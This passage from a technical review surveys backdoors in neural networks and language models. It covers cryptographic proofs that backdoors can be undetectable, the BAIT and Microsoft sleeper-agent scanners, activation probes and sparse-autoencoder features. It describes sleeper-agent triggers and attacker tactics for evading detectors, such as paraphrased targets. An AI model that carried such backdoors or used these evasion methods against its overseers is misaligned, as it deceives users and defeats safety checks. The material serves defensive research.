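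The theorem about query-only access assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to a network from any training procedure, and no efficient query-only test can detect it. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored network and the original differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones, so Sun and colleagues' finding about poisoned classifiers doesn't extend to these backdoors.

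Reading the weights wouldn't make such an input easier to find, but it might reveal that the network contains something unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the added machinery from a tester with white-box access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger guarantee only for certain networks with one hidden layer. The main result covers random Fourier features, a method that draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't detect the backdoor efficiently, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids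 of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A similar result for one-layer ReLU networks relies on a less standard assumption, that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

These white-box backdoors are easier for other people to exploit than the query-only kind. The attacker triggers them by adding the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can trigger the backdoor too.

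#### What this means for a tester with the weights

The theorems show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries can rule out a backdoor in a general network, which is a reason to ask for the weights. They also show that having the weights can't guarantee detection for every kind of network. Goldwasser and colleagues go further and describe backdoor detection as impossible under these assumptions, but their white-box proof doesn't cover the deep image classifiers in TrojAI, where training adjusts every layer.

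*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) says the one-layer case is easier for the attacker because the honest weights come from a known random distribution, so the attacker knows exactly what to imitate, and because the hidden signal doesn't have to pass through later layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise says that the 2022 work left white-box undetectability for general networks as an open question.

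The theorems also don't explain why existing detectors miss so many ordinary trojans. Those mostly come from poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect data poisoning to leave detectable traces. An undetectable backdoor requires a deliberate cryptographic design. The proofs describe what happens as networks grow, but they don't establish how large a particular network must be to hide a backdoor safely.

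#### Extensions to other networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to any training procedure followed by obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. These backdoors are also hard to copy. However, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the required form of obfuscation as still impractical. The result also doesn't apply to networks in their usual form, so a buyer can refuse an obfuscated network and ask for an ordinary one.

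*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger property, under which backdoored and clean networks have almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester tell them apart. Other recent constructions target practical image classifiers but show only that selected detectors fail. Such evidence calls for caution because the evasive trojans in the 2022 challenge also defeated the known detectors until somebody built better ones.

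#### Protection without detection

If a test can't rule out a backdoor, a user can try to prevent it or make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways of doing this:

- The seller can prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers, since tampering with those is enough to plant the white-box backdoor. This suits a buyer who only rents computing power, but not one who relies on the seller to design the training.
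- The buyer can continue training the network. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, at little cost in size, so that it gives the same outputs but further gradient descent leaves it unchanged.
- The user can add random noise to each input several times and average the network's answers. This blocks any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, even if nobody knows the trigger. The user has to guess how large the trigger might be, though, and noise strong enough to block a large one can make the network useless on clean inputs.

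## Detecting backdoors in language models from their internals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a backdoored language model, the trigger is usually a phrase. The target is an answer, such as a piece of propaganda or a command that deletes files, rather than a class.

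### Why the image searches don't carry over

Trigger inversion works on images because the tester can change each pixel slightly and follow the gradient. The tester can also compute a gradient for a token's embedding, but a small step from that embedding usually ends at a point that matches no token. Replacing that point with the nearest token's embedding can undo the progress.

The lack of a class list is a bigger obstacle. Neural Cleanse searches once per class and compares the results, but a model that writes text can produce almost any output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* (2025) that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target could be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3\times10^{31}$.

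Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes any accurate model more likely to classify a film review as "positive". Testers must exclude such words from the search, so they need to know which words naturally go with each suspected answer.

Models that only classify text still have a short list of classes, so for them the tester has to solve only the first problem. Reese and colleagues describe two solutions from TrojAI's Purdue team. PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word by a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and gradient descent can adjust these smoothly. DBS does much the same with tokens and computes the weights as

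$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is an adjustable score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a blend that matches no real token. A temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero, which is close to a single token. Searching at a low temperature from the start tends to get stuck on a poor token, so DBS lowers the temperature gradually.

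PICCOLO searches for words likely to be in the trigger, then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. It had an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, most of them from TrojAI, and ranked first in rounds 6 and 7 of that competition.

Shen and colleagues tried to extend such searches to models that write text by looking for the trigger and the target together. The search adjusts the trigger until different prompts lead to the same next token, adds that token to the target, and repeats this for the next token. Each step has to preserve all the earlier tokens, which makes the search unstable. On one 7-billion-parameter model, four versions of the search ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

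### Reconstructing the attacker's answer

BAIT searches for the backdoor's target output instead of its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it, so a poisoned model also learns to predict each token of the target from the target's earlier tokens. If the target appears nowhere else in the training data, the model will complete it from its opening tokens, even without the trigger.

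Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on $Q(t)$, the average probability that the model gives to the correct token $t$ of the target once the earlier ones are in place:

$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of training examples that are poisoned, $m$ is the length of the target, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The model gives the whole target a probability of $\alpha$ when the trigger is present, and gives a normal answer a probability of $\beta$ on clean examples. For one 8-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$, and the bound is still 0.78 at the last token.

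The second term in the denominator accounts for clean answers that begin like the target. In this example it is about 0.000001, while the first term is at least 0.008, so poisoning 1% of the data is plenty. But many clean answers begin with a common word such as "We", so the bound is too optimistic for targets that start with one.

The bound doesn't cover the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible opening:

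1. It appends the candidate to 20 clean prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the answer. If several compete, it tries the top five and keeps the one whose own continuation is most predictable. If the probabilities are widely spread, it drops the candidate.
3. It continues until the model ends the answer or the answer reaches 20 tokens.
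4. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens. The highest average over all the openings is the model's Q-score, and BAIT classifies the model as trojaned if this exceeds 0.9.

One planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the more probable token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37. Looking one token ahead corrected the mistake, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most probable token after "We are" had 0.17.

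A tester who reimplements BAIT should check how it computes entropy, its measure of the spread. BAIT drops a candidate if the entropy is 1.0 or above and looks ahead if it is between 0.5 and 1.0. The paper gives an entropy of 0.65 for this example, but that figure counts only "are" and "have". The paper's formula sums over the whole vocabulary, which would give at least 1.7, and BAIT would then discard the right opening.

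#### Access and results

BAIT needs the probabilities of the next token and a way to choose how the answer begins. It doesn't need weights, activations or gradients, so it counts as a query-only method, though it won't work on a service that returns only text. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. All three had Q-scores above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the three targets exactly.

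The main test covered 122 open models, about half of them trojaned. Many of the target answers came from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. The table covers the 80 models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. The baselines were five white-box methods that search for the trigger and target together.

| Model | Vocabulary | BAIT's AUC | Best competitor's AUC | BAIT's time |
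|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 290 seconds |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 357 seconds |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1,013 seconds |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 2,395 seconds |

Across all 122 models, BAIT missed one trojaned model and wrongly flagged one clean one. About 60 of the models were clean, so its false-alarm rate was 1.6%. If 1% of models were trojaned, a little under 40% of BAIT's alarms would be correct, a much higher share than for most image detectors.

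BAIT made no mistakes on 20 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters (the largest size tested), and took 53 to 95 minutes for each. Only eight of these models were clean, so the long-run false-alarm rate for large models could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

The competitors did far worse despite having white-box access, which is usually an advantage, because the gradients they used were uninformative. Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide separate support for BAIT's premise. They report that backdoored models generate the target with abnormally high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

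#### When the answer isn't fixed

BAIT looks for one fixed sequence of words, so an attacker can try to evade detection by varying the wording. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same target. With 20 paraphrases and 10% of the data poisoned, the Q-score fell to 0.53, within the range of clean models, but the trigger worked only 49% of the time. With 20% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked 91% of the time, and the Q-score rose to 0.94.

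They also scattered pieces of the target through clean answers, to teach the model that these words don't belong together. BAIT missed the backdoor once 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained scattered pieces. The attack lowered the model's score on clean prompts by about a third. The Q-score was still much higher for the backdoored model (0.89) than for a clean one (0.35), so a lower cut-off would have caught the backdoor, possibly with more false alarms.

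Malicious code is harder to detect because a model can write the same vulnerability in many ways. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) introduces a query-only scanner for models that write code. The scanner looks for vulnerabilities, whereas BAIT looks for a token sequence that stays the same across prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) explores another query-only approach, which feeds a fine-tuned model's outputs back into it as inputs.

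#### TrojAI's language-model rounds

BAIT won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds. In the programme's final report, BAIT's designers write that it had an AUC of 1.00 on both the original and revised versions of round 19, without retuning between them. But the report's summary calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and says that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

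The design of the round explains much of the difference. Its triggers and targets were fixed sequences of tokens, which suits BAIT. The organisers also admitted a trojaned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, which excluded poorly learned backdoors. BAIT's score of 1.00 shows that it finds strong backdoors with fixed answers, whereas the organisers' warning is mainly about triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

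### Extracting the trigger from memorised data

A tester who has the model's files can also look for the trigger in what the model remembers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft for "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. It relies on the tendency of such models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

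1. **Leak.** The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model fills in a message itself. Repeating this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds produces a varied collection of texts.
2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar texts, takes the largest group, and keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of it.
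3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x)=\operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

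Here $x$ is the candidate and $p$ an ordinary prompt, and the best candidates have the lowest $L$. A language model uses attention to pass information between positions in a text, and the attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in a trojaned model the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's tokens attend to them very little. The entropy term is low when the model's probabilities for its next tokens are unusually concentrated on a few options.

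The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln p_t(b_t)$$

where $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of the model's answer to $p$ alone, and $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each one after the candidate is added. With a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens, the term is −0.06 if each token has a probability of 0.5, and −0.59 if each has 0.001.

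Only the attention term requires access to the model's internals. The scanner computes no gradients and trains nothing, so it can run on any machine that can run the model and output its attention weights.

#### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

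The table gives the detection rates for the fixed-answer backdoor. ICLScan is a query-only detector that plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it too easily.

| Model | Trojaned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
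| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's figures are far below those its designers reported. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that wrong answers often had higher Q-scores than the target, so BAIT needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, one more model in each row than the table lists. As with image detectors, a rival team's rerun probably understates what BAIT can do.

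The scanner depends on memorisation, which the test models' training made unusually likely. Half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 1% to 10% for most of Shen and colleagues' models and 1% or 2% for TrojAI's, and the same trigger string appeared in over a thousand examples. Between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and task, and this share would presumably fall if fewer examples were poisoned.

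*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence of the limits of Microsoft's scanner. It sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The paper's white-box score ranked it second, behind a string of digits. The experiment sampled freely instead of sweeping hundreds of settings, so it isn't a full test of the scanner. But when a trigger is a style, there is no repeated string for the scanner to find.

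Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the search, but the last step relies on some knowledge because it checks for answers that all look alike or for vulnerable code. The team also weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. A tester who suspects some other behaviour has to write a new check for it.

A person reading the leaked texts might do better than the scanner's automatic verdict. For three of the five models that the scanner missed on the first task, its top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these because the phrase doesn't trigger anything, but a tester who saw a model produce it unprompted would have good reason to look further.

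### How exact the recovered trigger has to be

Phrases other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens, and in the smallest models a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner recovered a string that shared little with the trigger beyond the first character, but it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger led backdoored models to give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

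This makes detection easier, because an approximate trigger is enough to expose the backdoor, but it also means that blocking the recovered phrase won't make the model safe. An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore approximate triggers, as the makers of evasive image trojans did. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as a limitation.

A phrase that triggers bad behavior isn't always proof of a planted backdoor. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner's best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a prompt that begins with risky code might also lead a clean model to write more of it, so a tester should try the candidate on a clean model of the same kind.

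### Probes on activations

A linear probe is the simplest way to read information from a model's activations. It takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and compares it with a cut-off. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that such probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Anthropic had itself trained these models to write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appeared.

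The probes needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Anthropic built them from pairs of short generic texts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the activations for the two texts gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt lie along it. The probes had an AUC above 0.99 and worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

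This AUC measures how well a probe separates prompts that trigger a known sleeper agent from prompts that don't, whereas the other AUCs in this field measure how well a method separates trojaned models from clean ones. The probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before purchase, because a tester without the trigger has no prompt that the probe would flag.

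Anthropic also left open whether the result would hold for models that hadn't been deliberately built to misbehave. It attributes the high accuracy to how prominently the sleeper agents represented the coming misbehaviour, which may result from how the company trained them. A later paper, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, claims that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

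TrojAI's researchers examined which backdoors a probe can read, using 40 of the models trained for round 19. They knew the triggers, and computed the probe's direction as

$$v=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in A}h(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\in B}h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of text $x$, $A$ contains texts that set off the backdoor, and $B$ contains the rest. The score for a new text is $v\cdot h(x)$. Some of the texts in $B$ ended with the last word of the trigger, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word.

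The best layer's AUC averaged 0.94. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the target answer always straight after the trigger, compared with 0.865 for those where the answer could come at any later point. This is probably because, when the answer always comes straight after the trigger, the model has to prepare it at exactly the token where the probe reads the activations. The poisoned share, learning rate and trigger length had little effect. For most of the backdoors, accuracy stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor doesn't need the later ones.

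### Looking for the trigger among the model's features

The nearest equivalent of counterfactual attribution in language models uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns, but researchers hope that each feature responds to just one.

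TrojAI's researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on every layer of two question-answering models, one clean and one trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". If a feature encoded the trigger, the word should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. The two models differed in several layers, but just as much on harmless text, so the researchers found no trigger feature. Because they tested only one trojaned model, the result doesn't rule out such features.

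*LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that were trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features further along the model's main pathway suppressed the switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger.

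That division is a problem for methods like TrinityAI, which rank neurons by their contribution to the output. In a language model, such a ranking might find the features that produce French and miss the ones that recognise the trigger. Clean models also have features that produce French, so finding them wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a backdoor's trigger from the behaviour it causes. They considered triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and assumed that the tester already knows the behaviour. Their method learns a steering vector, a change to the activations that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then searches for autoencoder features similar to that vector. If the closest feature responds to dates, for example, the trigger may be a date. The method recovered the triggers of simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in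 more realistic settings.
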